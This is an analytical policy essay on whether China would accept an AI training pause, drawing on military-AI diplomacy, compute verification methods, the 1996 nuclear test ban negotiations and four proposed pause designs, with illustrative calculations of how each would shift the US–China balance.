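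The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates, by contrast, were seeking a text everyone could accept.

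China sounded more willing, and Bot Mutiny lists it among the countries that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. China's foreign ministry has said it supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after countries agree on how to define the weapons and which ones the rules should cover.

China's own definition would make such a treaty easy for it to accept. *China's position on autonomous weapons* lists the five features China proposed in 2018: the weapon must be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once activated, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and expand its abilities by learning on its own. Hardly any army would want a weapon it couldn't switch off. In a later working paper, China (2022) proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, and again began its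 description of the unacceptable kind with lethality and autonomy. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, China could sign and still build nearly everything it is likely to want.

Earlier in 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign a broader declaration on responsible military AI. An expert quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* explains that both have secrets to protect, that such rules are hard to verify, and that each fears the other would break them. All three reasons would apply more strongly to a limit on training, so both governments would probably want some exemption and disagree about how large it should be.

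### What 5 per cent would mean

Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of computing power and China has 100, and the agreement lets each country exempt 5 per cent of its total for military work. The United States could then use 50 units, half of China's total, while China could use 5.

Suppose also that training a model at today's frontier takes 100 unit-months, for example 25 units running for four months. The time for one such run is

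**Months = 100 / exempt units**

The table compares the percentage rule with two rules that give both countries the same number of units.

| Rule | US exempt units | Chinese exempt units | US time for one run | Chinese time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent each | 50 | 5 (5% of its stock) | 2 months | 20 months |
| 5 units each | 5 | 5 (5% of its stock) | 20 months | 20 months |
| 50 units each | 50 | 50 (50% of its stock) | 2 months | 2 months |

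In a two-year pause, the 5 per cent rule would let the United States complete 12 runs of today's size, or a single run 12 times as large, while China could complete one of today's size. At the sixfold annual growth in the earlier example, a run 12 times as large equals about 17 months of progress (ln 12 / ln 6 years). The American exemption could therefore allow most of the progress the pause was meant to prevent.

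The gap in units would also grow. If both countries doubled their stock of chips every year, after two years the American exemption would be 200 units and the Chinese one 20. The ratio would still be 10 to 1, but the United States could finish a run of today's size in two weeks. A quota fixed in units on the day of signing would avoid this.

Equal quotas suit China better than the percentage rule, provided they are small. If each country were allowed 50 units, China would have to take half its chips away from companies and hospitals to match the American programme. A quota of 5 units each would take no more chips from those users than the percentage rule would, and it would cut the American exemption by nine tenths.

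American negotiators would object that this gives China parity in military training, which it could not reach by itself. They could also argue that the United States has allies to defend and needs more computing power for military use. One compromise would let each country exempt a percentage of its chips for running and fine-tuning military models but forbid large training runs on those chips. The United States would keep its advantage in computing power for military use, and China would no longer have to fear that the United States was secretly training a new generation of models. This would work only if someone could check what the exempt chips were being used for.

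### What inspectors could detect

Inspectors have several sources of evidence, and each has gaps.

| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Roughly how many chips a country has | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Power use | Large undeclared sites, and sometimes the pattern of a training run | A run spread over several sites or disguised as other work |
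| Network traffic | Thousands of chips working on one job | Training that resembles inference |
| On-site visits | Whether the declared chips are there and the records match their work | Undeclared sites and closed rooms |

A chip count would start from the manufacturers' sales records, and inspectors would compare serial numbers with the chips in each building. This would work fairly well for American companies, which buy from a few suppliers, but badly for China, which has many smuggled chips.

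Power use is harder to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws around 140 megawatts, and its substations and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. The pattern of power use may also help show whether the cluster is training a model or serving the public. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so power use can swing every few seconds. Power use for public inference rises and falls with users' daily activity. But operators can smooth the swings in training with batteries, or by running useless calculations during the pauses.

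Network traffic has to be measured inside the building. Chips in a training run exchange a lot of data with each other and very little with the outside world, while a public chatbot has constant outside traffic. But a classified system that answers questions for intelligence analysts also has little outside traffic, so it could be mistaken for a training run. Reinforcement learning could also be mistaken for inference.

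Inspectors could settle many of these doubts by visiting laboratories, picking a piece of recorded work at random and rerunning it to see whether they got the same result. They would need the code and the data, which are what a military laboratory most wants to protect. On-site inspection was also among the hardest questions in the nuclear test ban negotiations.

Much of this technology still has to be developed. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND wants the United States to develop ways to monitor computing power at home and abroad and to verify possible agreements.

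Even accurate inspection would restrict China more than the United States. In the example above, a secret run needs 25 units for four months, so the United States would have to hide 2.5 per cent of its chips and China 25 per cent. A count accurate to within 5 per cent would detect the Chinese run but miss the American one, in effect giving the United States an exemption.

Speed matters too. Suppose that each country hides a run on its 5 per cent of exempt chips, and that inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering it. The chance of discovery is

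**1 − 0.9^m**

where m is the number of months the run takes. The American run takes two months and has a 19 per cent chance of discovery. The Chinese run takes 20 months and has an 88 per cent chance.

### Why inspection may cost China more

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the country that accepts it. The usual cautionary example is Iraq, where American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in the 1990s to listen to the communications of Saddam Hussein's security services.

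For China, the most dangerous secrets to reveal concern its supply of chips. Inspectors would learn from serial numbers which Nvidia chips had been smuggled, which might lead American investigators to the sellers. They would also learn how well Huawei's chips really work and how many are usable. The United States could use this information to tighten export controls during or after the pause. If the inspectors found fewer chips than Washington expected, American officials would know they could break the agreement with less fear of a Chinese response.

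Inspections could also expose American secrets. American models are better, so a Chinese inspector who saw their code would learn more than an American inspector would in a Chinese laboratory. But inspectors can count chips without seeing the code, and China would learn little from a chip count because American companies already publish much about their data centres and what they spend on them.

Negotiators could reduce the exposure by keeping inspectors out of the most secret rooms. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host country cover sensitive equipment during a visit. Under an AI agreement, an electricity meter at the fence could show that a military data centre stayed within its power limit without revealing anything about its models. It would not show whether the chips were training a model or only running one, so it suits a small quota better than a rule about what the chips may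 do. It would also give Washington a good estimate of how much computing power the Chinese military has, which Beijing may regard as one of its most important secrets.

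## The 1996 nuclear test ban, which China joined from behind

China has once before accepted a freeze while it was behind. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. China helped negotiate it between January 1994 and August 1996, while still testing new warheads. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) calls the treaty the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons.

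### Starting positions

Weapons designers use test explosions to find out whether a new warhead works, especially a smaller and lighter one. China had far less testing experience than the United States. In Heilmann (2016), *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, China's chief negotiator calls his country one of the "junior" nuclear powers. The table includes the yield (the energy of an explosion, expressed as an amount of TNT) that each country in 1994 wanted the treaty to permit, according to Johnson (2009), *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks.

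| Country | Total tests | Last test | Yield it wanted to permit in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 1,000 | September 1992 | 1.8 kilograms |
| Soviet Union/Russia | About 715 | October 1990 | 10 tons |
| France | About 200 | January 1996 | 100 to 300 tons |
| United Kingdom | 45 | November 1991 | About 45 kilograms |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Officially none; perhaps 500 tons if the others won an exemption |

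The countries that had conducted fewer tests wanted larger exemptions, except for Britain, which worked closely with American weapons scientists. The United States already had most of the data it needed.

China officially took a stricter position. It asked for a text with "no loopholes or ambiguities" because it feared that more advanced countries would gain more from any small explosions the treaty allowed. In August 1995 the United States and France agreed to ban explosions of any size, and Britain soon followed. A Chinese negotiator could similarly object that a military exemption from a training pause would benefit more advanced countries most.

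### The negotiation

In October 1993 China promised to work for a treaty "no later than 1996". Johnson writes that Chinese delegates took this to mean no earlier than 1996 and often complained of being rushed. The committee's first chairman, the Mexican ambassador Miguel Marín Bosch, planned to present a complete draft in mid-1994 but dropped the plan after France, Britain and, more mildly, China objected.

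China kept testing about twice a year and carried out six explosions during the talks. One came on 15 May 1995, four days after China and the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed that nuclear powers should exercise "utmost restraint" in testing. France also hurried to finish, setting off six bombs between September 1995 and January 1996, partly to collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. China was then the only country still testing. It carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium the same day.

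China's most unusual demand at the talks was permission to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions, for purposes such as excavation or mining. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried these and given them up. Because the same device could serve as a bomb, allowing them could also have let countries develop weapons. China proposed to limit the explosions to the recognised nuclear powers, under international supervision. Sha argued that a populous developing country with little energy and few minerals per person could not give up a potentially useful technology for ever.

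Almost every other delegation opposed China's demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Most had assumed that China would trade the demand away, but China had staked so much prestige on it that they began to fear it would reject the treaty. On 6 June 1996 Sha accepted a temporary ban on such explosions, and Canada helped China draft a compromise. A future conference may consider allowing them if a member asks, but amending the treaty would require all the parties to agree at that conference and again at a second one. This let Beijing say it had kept the option open, though the other delegations could be fairly sure that nobody would use it.

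China also wanted the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use them against countries that had none. It had pledged no first use on its own in 1964. Many developing countries liked the idea but would not hold up a test ban for it. Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, who chaired the committee in 1996, left China's proposed article on these promises out of his draft treaty.

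On-site inspection caused more trouble. The treaty set up a worldwide network of stations to record shock waves, sound and airborne radioactivity, but some suspicious events would need a visit to the site. The United States wanted to let countries request a visit based on any information, including their own intelligence. China objected that this would give the Americans the role of "world police". It was wary because in 1993 the United States had accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and a search had found none.

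Under the compromise, countries may use national intelligence if they collect it in line with "generally recognised principles of international law", which negotiators took to exclude espionage. Ramaker's draft required a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member council, or 26 votes, to authorise an inspection, but China wanted two thirds, or 34. Sha threatened not to sign, then bargained directly with the Americans, and they settled on 30. The treaty also lets the host country keep inspectors away from secrets unrelated to nuclear testing.

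China also got its way on when the treaty would take effect. With Russia and Britain, it insisted that every country capable of testing had to join first, including India, which had made clear it would stay out. The final text requires ratification by 44 named countries, and some still haven't ratified. The treaty has therefore never entered into force, and nobody can use the inspection procedure that China fought over.

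The UN General Assembly approved the text on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China signed on 24 September, the first day it could. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

### Why China signed

One explanation is that China's weapons designers had finished the tests they needed. The timing fits, because China resisted an early deadline, tested until eight weeks before the signing and then stopped. Western analysts generally think the last tests proved a smaller warhead for a new mobile missile, the DF-31. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998), by the Chinese military arms control specialist Zou Yunhua, says China already had an "effective nuclear force for self-defense" and would keep its weapons safe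 and reliable without testing.

Gill and Medeiros found that China's military scientists had deep misgivings about the treaty, which would constrain later modernisation. This implies that further tests would still have been useful to them. Technical readiness therefore explains why China was able to stop testing in 1996 better than it explains why China chose to.

Gill and Medeiros put more weight on China's image. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Beijing was trying to repair its international reputation. It had called for nuclear disarmament for decades, and nearly all developing countries supported the treaty. Refusing to join would have made China look hypocritical to the countries it claimed to speak for. When the government announced its moratorium, it said it was partly responding to the appeal from countries without nuclear weapons. That statement proves little on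 its own, because governments like to present their decisions as generous, but it shows whose approval Beijing wanted.

China also faced direct pressure from abroad. Japan suspended its grants to China after the May 1995 test, and protesters gathered at Chinese embassies in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, three countries near China's Lop Nur test site. China tested again in August, after Japan had begun to cut its grants. Some analysts think it cancelled another test that autumn to avoid losing more Japanese aid, but it tested twice more in 1996. Japan never stopped its soft loans, which made up most of its official funding for China. Foreign pressure may have led China to drop one test, but it didn't stop the programme before the date China had set.

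A more hopeful explanation is that Chinese officials came to believe that arms restraint made their country safer. In *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston called this kind of change learning and distinguished it from adaptation, in which officials pursue their old goals by new means. He found mostly adaptation in Chinese policy up to then. In his later book *Social States* (2008), he explained China's acceptance of the test ban largely by its concern for its standing among other countries.

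Sha's recollections contain some evidence of both. He says that Beijing decided at the last minute in 1995 to oppose a permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that he persuaded it to reverse the decision after he arrived in New York for the conference. He argued that a 25-year extension would encourage other countries to prepare nuclear weapons for the day it ended, which sounds like learning. But he also argued that many developing countries supported a permanent extension and that China should not oppose them. Sha was speaking 21 years later about his own success, so he may have exaggerated his role. His story concerns a different treaty, but it suggests that Beijing's position could change very late.

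The explanations fit together fairly well. Readiness probably determined when China would stop testing, and concern for its image helped Beijing overrule its scientists' remaining objections. Nobody can tell from this history whether China would have signed in 1996 if its weapons designers had needed two more years.

### The build-up and the accusations since

The treaty limits explosions but not the number of weapons. Outside estimates put China's arsenal at somewhat more than 200 warheads in 1996 and at least 600 by 2025, so it roughly tripled without another acknowledged test. China had accepted a limit on improving its weapons but always refused one on their number. The South China Morning Post's *China should 'fine-tune' nuclear weapons policy amid US pressure, ex-diplomat says* reports that Sha, now retired, believes it is only "a matter of time" before China joins an arms control pact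 with the United States and Russia, but that this depends on American reductions.

In February 2026 the United States accused China for the first time of breaking the ban. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had conducted a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with explosive yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

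*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the monitoring network recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tons at which it can reliably detect a test. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that might have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. In rock like that at Lop Nur, decoupling reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons.

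China called the accusation groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. That charge was plausible, because Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis" with other countries. China still presents its record as a sign of good character. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked 30 years of the moratorium by praising its "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

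The two governments have since discussed the dispute privately, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

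A week later, reports emerged that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, covering American national laboratories and similar Chinese facilities. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, write that the Trump administration was pushing for the visits, but CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN source who said China raised the idea first. If the source is right, Beijing may be less opposed to foreign visitors than its 1996 position suggests, at least when the visits are mutual and it has agreed to each one.

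### Lessons for a training pause

A training pause announced in advance would give laboratories a reason to finish their biggest runs before it began, as China and France finished their nuclear tests before the ban. Who gained from the rush would depend on who stopped first. The United States stopped testing in 1992, while China carried out seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996. If American laboratories likewise stopped training a year before China had to, Chinese ones might reach the public frontier in that time, since the earlier estimates of their catch-up time range from three to eleven months. The two countries would then begin the pause near parity. If both kept training until the deadline, the rush would favour the Americans, who have more chips. Rushing would also tempt both sides to skip safety tests.

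China would probably ask for its old conditions on inspection too. American evidence of an undeclared Chinese data centre would often come from intelligence about smuggled chips, the kind of source China tried to exclude in 1996. Under the test ban, a council votes on inspection requests, which gave China some protection against abuse. A two-country agreement would have no such council, so it would need either a neutral body to judge requests or a fixed number of visits that neither side could refuse.

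China's argument for peaceful nuclear explosions resembles its present claims about development rights. Sha called it an important matter of principle that arms control should not hinder peaceful technology, but less than three months later he accepted a temporary ban on such explosions. Such strong language is therefore weak evidence that Beijing will refuse a deal. However, peaceful explosions had no proven economic value, while a training halt would cause real losses for AI companies and their customers.

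China was also under more diplomatic pressure in 1996 than it is now over AI. By the time it signed, the other four nuclear powers had stopped testing and most of the world wanted a treaty. No leading AI power has stopped training, and China would not be isolated if it refused a pause today.

Cheating would be harder to detect under a training pause than under the test ban, and it could matter more. Instruments in other countries might detect a nuclear test large enough to prove a much better warhead. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that tests below 100 tons are useful mainly for safety and for simple low-yield designs. A hidden training run might leave no signal that other countries could detect, and it could produce a new generation of models.

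The biggest difference from an AI pause is that China already had a working deterrent in 1996. Its missiles could reach American cities, and a country that can retaliate doesn't need warheads as advanced as its rival's. China could therefore stop testing without leaving itself defenceless, even though it had carried out about a thousand fewer tests than the United States. No known level of AI capability would protect a follower in the same way, whatever the leader built. If Chinese leaders thought their present models were enough to deter the United States, a halt would look much more like the test ban. If they feared that a better American model could disable their defences, they would have to decide whether a halt by both countries was safer than trying to catch up.

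## How the terms of a pause change China's balance

People outside government have proposed terms for a pause, though neither Washington nor Beijing has. Four of these proposals are specific enough to assess what China would lose under each: a speed limit on AI that builds AI, a set of limits on how well models predict text, a draft treaty against large training runs, and a cap on new data centres.

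### A speed limit on recursive self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for American legislation, the most novel of which is a waiting period. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, which may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's safety and security staff may use a new model from the first day.

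Making researchers wait before using a new AI model would delay superintelligence only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

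If only American companies had to wait, they would lose those four months and China would lose nothing. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to eight months, so China could gain a good deal by staying out. It would still give up little by joining, because its companies could sell their new models during the wait and no data centre would stand idle.

The wait would probably also set Chinese laboratories back less than American ones. If a new model made American research 30 per cent faster and a weaker Chinese model made Chinese research 15 per cent faster, American laboratories would lose 18 days of work during a 60-day wait and Chinese laboratories would lose 9.

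Inspection is the most burdensome term for China. An electricity meter can't show which model an engineer used to write a piece of code, so Amodei's plan relies on evaluators inside the companies. Leicht and Singer say such evaluators would have access to internal models, logs and communications, and warn that the science of verification is still young. Beijing would have to let outsiders read DeepSeek researchers' messages, or persuade Washington to trust Chinese evaluators.

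### OpenAI's limits on perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word fragment that actually comes next, its loss over n fragments is

**L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)**

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right fragment a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a one-in-three chance has a perplexity of 3. Developers measure this after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

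Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Each laboratory would promise not to cross an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman then suggested that the limits loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they named no first limit, inspector or penalty.

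Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that loss is easy to game and leaves out reinforcement learning, so using it would push laboratories to rely more on that method. As an example of what loss misses, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

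The best estimate of how much a perplexity limit would slow progress comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, in which Ivanov fitted the Epoch AI scores of 19 open-weight models to their perplexity and release date. At constant perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A limit would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models and for laboratories trying to get around the limit.

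Chinese laboratories could improve their pretraining until they reached the limit, and then both countries would compete on reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. Suppose Chinese models at the limit gained 6.9 points a year and American models, with more chips, gained 50% more. After two years, China would match the United States on the measure the agreement used, but its models would be about 7 points behind, or six months of progress at the frontier's long-run pace.

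Chinese laboratories might also take longer to reach the limit than the usual estimates of China's lag suggest. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A laboratory six months behind the new trend would have to reduce its loss by 0.078 to catch up. That would take six months if it had found the same improvements as OpenAI, but three and a half years at the old pace.

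The proposal has already given China information about unreleased models, which it would want from any ceiling. OpenAI's published curve includes an unreleased model from November. Anthropic's includes three, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Enforcing a limit would take much more than published curves, because inspectors would have to run each raw model on text that its developer had never seen. A developer could also spoil the score on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

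### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². The coalition would also cap further training of existing models at 10²³ operations and ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI. The ban would last until development could continue safely, which might take decades.

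The training limit in MIRI's treaty is far below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took four times as much compute. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, but that ceiling is still a hundred times MIRI's limit. The treaty would therefore halt both countries where they are.

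An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. MIRI proposes that governments move every cluster larger than this into declared, monitored buildings. Such a low limit requires very close inspection, because 16 H100s fit in a small room and use about 22 kilowatts with cooling. Under this rule, China would have to declare nearly all its smuggled chips, along with many military ones.

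Ordinary business would suffer less than one might expect from such strict terms. The small fine-tuning job described earlier uses about a twelfth of the computing operations that would trigger monitoring. Chinese companies could still adapt existing models for factories and hospitals, as long as the research ban didn't cover that work.

The treaty's main disadvantage for China would be staying second in models indefinitely, and the companies that hope to build general AI would lose their purpose. Its main benefit would be that it does more than the other three proposals to remove the danger from American systems. A government that feared losing control of AI might therefore prefer the treaty to the other three, while one that shared Di's doubts about superintelligence would rank it last.

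### A cap on new data centres

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. Under its proposal, which borrows from nuclear inspection, governments would declare their large sites, and inspectors would account for chips as they do for uranium and visit sites at short notice.

The effect on China depends on how negotiators divide the allowance. Suppose the United States has 70 units of computing power and China has 10. A new gigawatt adds 3 units in the United States and 1 in China, because American chips do more computing with the same electricity. The proportional rule divides the allowance in proportion to the two countries' data-centre capacity at the end of 2025.

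| Rule | US adds | China adds | US–China ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 30 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts | 8 |
| Proportional caps | 13 gigawatts | 7 gigawatts | 6.4 |
| Equal caps | 10 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts | 5 |

An equal cap would hardly restrict China for some time. All the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would use about 1.2 gigawatts if they were as efficient as the H100, and they are probably less efficient, which would make the figure somewhat higher. The earlier worry that a hardware cap would deprive Chinese chip makers of orders therefore applies only if the cap is low enough to restrict China.

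American companies could get around the cap in two ways. First, they could put better chips into existing data centres. If that doubled their original 70 units while China's stayed the same, the American-to-Chinese ratio under equal caps would be 8.5, worse for China than no cap. Second, the proposal lets other countries build more for their own populations, and American companies could rent that capacity unless the cap counted data centres by who uses them.

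The cap would also leave room for a lot of training. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 H100s drawing 45 megawatts for three months, so a one-gigawatt site could support more than 20 such runs at once. Continuations argues that the cap would work because recursive self-improvement needs huge additions of capacity. But a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. China would gain ground under an equal cap, but the cap might give it little protection from the danger.

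### The four proposals compared

| | Amodei's speed limit | OpenAI's perplexity limits | MIRI's treaty | Gigawatt cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of pause | Rate limit | Ceiling that rises in steps | Halt | Hardware cap |
| Compute gap | Follows chip supply, with tighter US controls | Follows chip supply | Follows chip supply, but matters less while large runs are banned | Narrows if the caps are equal |
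| Chips | No limit on numbers | No limit on numbers | Monitored in all but the smallest clusters | Counted; new sites limited |
| Open weights | The wait does not restrict them | Laboratories could publish up to the limit | Old weights stay in use; no new large models | No restriction |
| Military work | Rules are for companies | Rules are for laboratories that agree | Training limits bind governments too | No exemption proposed |
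| Inspection | Evaluators inside laboratories | Tests of raw models | Nearly every cluster | Large sites and chip accounts |

American negotiators would least like the proposals that do least harm to China's position. An equal gigawatt cap would bind the United States at once but China only years later. The speed limit suits Washington better, especially because Amodei wants it alongside tighter export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the three bills he supports: MATCH, which would bring allied makers of chipmaking machines into line with US rules; AI Overwatch, which would give Congress a say over chip sales; and Chip Security, which would require exported chips to reveal their location.

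### Relief from export controls

Washington could make any of these less burdensome for China by offering something in return. Few people have worked out such terms in public. Lawfare discusses one attempt, the AI Futures Project's roadmap *AI 2040*. To test a plan for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040* writes out how the United States and China might carry it through.

The obvious trade is relief from the export controls, and Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 give a rough idea of its value. If Chinese chip production did badly, China would face a compute ratio of 17 under strict controls and 5 under the looser policy. If those ratios applied to the largest training runs, then with sixfold annual growth, as in the earlier example, the first American runs after a restart would put China 19 months behind under strict controls and 11 months behind under the looser policy. Relief would therefore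 shorten China's lag by about eight months. If production did well, the ratios would be 5 and 3, and relief would shorten the lag by about three and a half months.

The US objection is that relief from export controls would give China the means to break the agreement. Beijing would worry that Washington might restore the controls as soon as training resumed. That risk depends on the kind of relief. A cloud company can cut off rented chips overnight, while chips inside China keep working for years. Lithography machines would help China the longest, although they need foreign parts and engineers. The kinds of relief that China could trust most would also be the hardest for the United States to withdraw if China cheated.

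In the earlier example, China needed relief worth more than 7 to join. If A is what it receives at the start, B is what the United States promises for later, and q is the chance Beijing gives that promise, then

**R = A + q × B**

A promise worth 10 with a 60 per cent chance of being kept is worth only 6 to China, which is too little for it to join. If the United States delivers 4 at once and promises the other 6, the package is worth 7.6, and China joins. Washington would then lose the 4 if China broke the agreement the next day.

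### Monitored chips and shared benefits

The United States could limit that risk by supplying chips under supervision, in data centres where inspectors could check that the chips were running existing models and not doing large training runs. This would ease the shortage that Chinese users already face. American critics would reply that chips are interchangeable, so supplying some for customers would free others for training. If China had 60 units serving customers and 40 for training, and received 30 more for customers, it could move 30 of its own to training when the pause ended, raising its training total from 40 to 70.

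Beijing would distrust the monitoring. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. A chip that can report its location might also let someone switch it off remotely. After the pause ended, China could rely on such chips only if its engineers could verify that the monitoring could not disable them, and if China already had the spare parts.

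Shared benefits could mean access to American models at low prices, or to the medicines and materials that those models help discover. Americans object that access to the models makes distillation easier, and Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies. China would have little reason to trust a promise of continued online access, because the United States could end it in a day. But nobody could take back the formula of a drug or the design of a battery once Chinese scientists had it. A deal that shared such results every few months would therefore need less trust than one that offered online access to models.

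### Quotas, end dates and a right to catch up

Equal quotas would let each country use the same number of chips for training. American negotiators would object that this gives away an advantage on which their companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars. China would lose most of the benefit when the pause ended. If the United States had 70 units of computing power and each side could train on 5, the United States could train on all 70 again once the quota expired. China would restart with a smaller gap only if the pause limited the hardware itself, as the gigawatt cap would.

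A fixed end date would matter most under a halt. If Beijing expected to catch up anyway, a date would limit what it lost by waiting. OpenAI's plan instead makes each step depend on a safety milestone, so if American companies decided when they had reached it, they would in effect decide when China could resume. The US objection to a date is that the research might not be finished by then, and laboratories might stockpile chips and ideas while they waited. Beijing could trust a date more easily than a judgement about safety, but it would still have no assurance about export controls after the halt ended. Under a ceiling, China would want a long minimum term, since it needs perhaps three to eleven months to draw level.

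A right to reach the ceiling would let Chinese laboratories keep training until they caught up. McCandlish's figure suggests that this right would be useful even without new chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about a thirtieth of the million H100s assumed in the earlier illustration. Chinese laboratories would need more chips for experiments, and more still if their methods were less efficient, but on paper Huawei's 2026 output alone would be far more than enough.

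American officials would object that they were standing still so that China could catch up, and that China might leave the agreement once it had. China would find this the easiest of the six trades to trust, because it would get most of the benefit during the pause. But it couldn't count on staying level afterward, since American companies would restart with more chips. A Chinese negotiator might therefore combine this right with a hardware cap, and an American negotiator might accept it only in steps, with an inspection before each.

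### Tighter controls as pressure to join

The United States could also try to make refusing a pause worse for China by tightening export controls. The earlier calculation measures what China would lose by joining against N, the position it expects without a pause. Stricter controls lower N, so a pause looks better by comparison. The pressure would be greatest in 2027 and 2028, when the controls hurt China most.

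The same controls can also lower P, the position China expects with a pause, which weakens this argument. If the controls stay in force and the ratio reaches 17 whether or not China joins, China is 19 months behind after the restart. Joining would change its position only while the pause lasted. If joining brought the ratio down to 5, refusing would leave China eight months further behind. As Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat persuades only if the other side believes it can avoid the punishment by complying.

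Amodei's plan fails that test. He wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so Beijing would get no relief from the controls in return for cooperating. The controls may still serve his main purpose, which is to buy time for safety research. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia and its allies are betting instead that keeping China dependent on American computing will create strategic leverage. A threat to cut off that supply does come with a condition, but Beijing anticipates it and has been discouraging companies from buying American chips for that reason.

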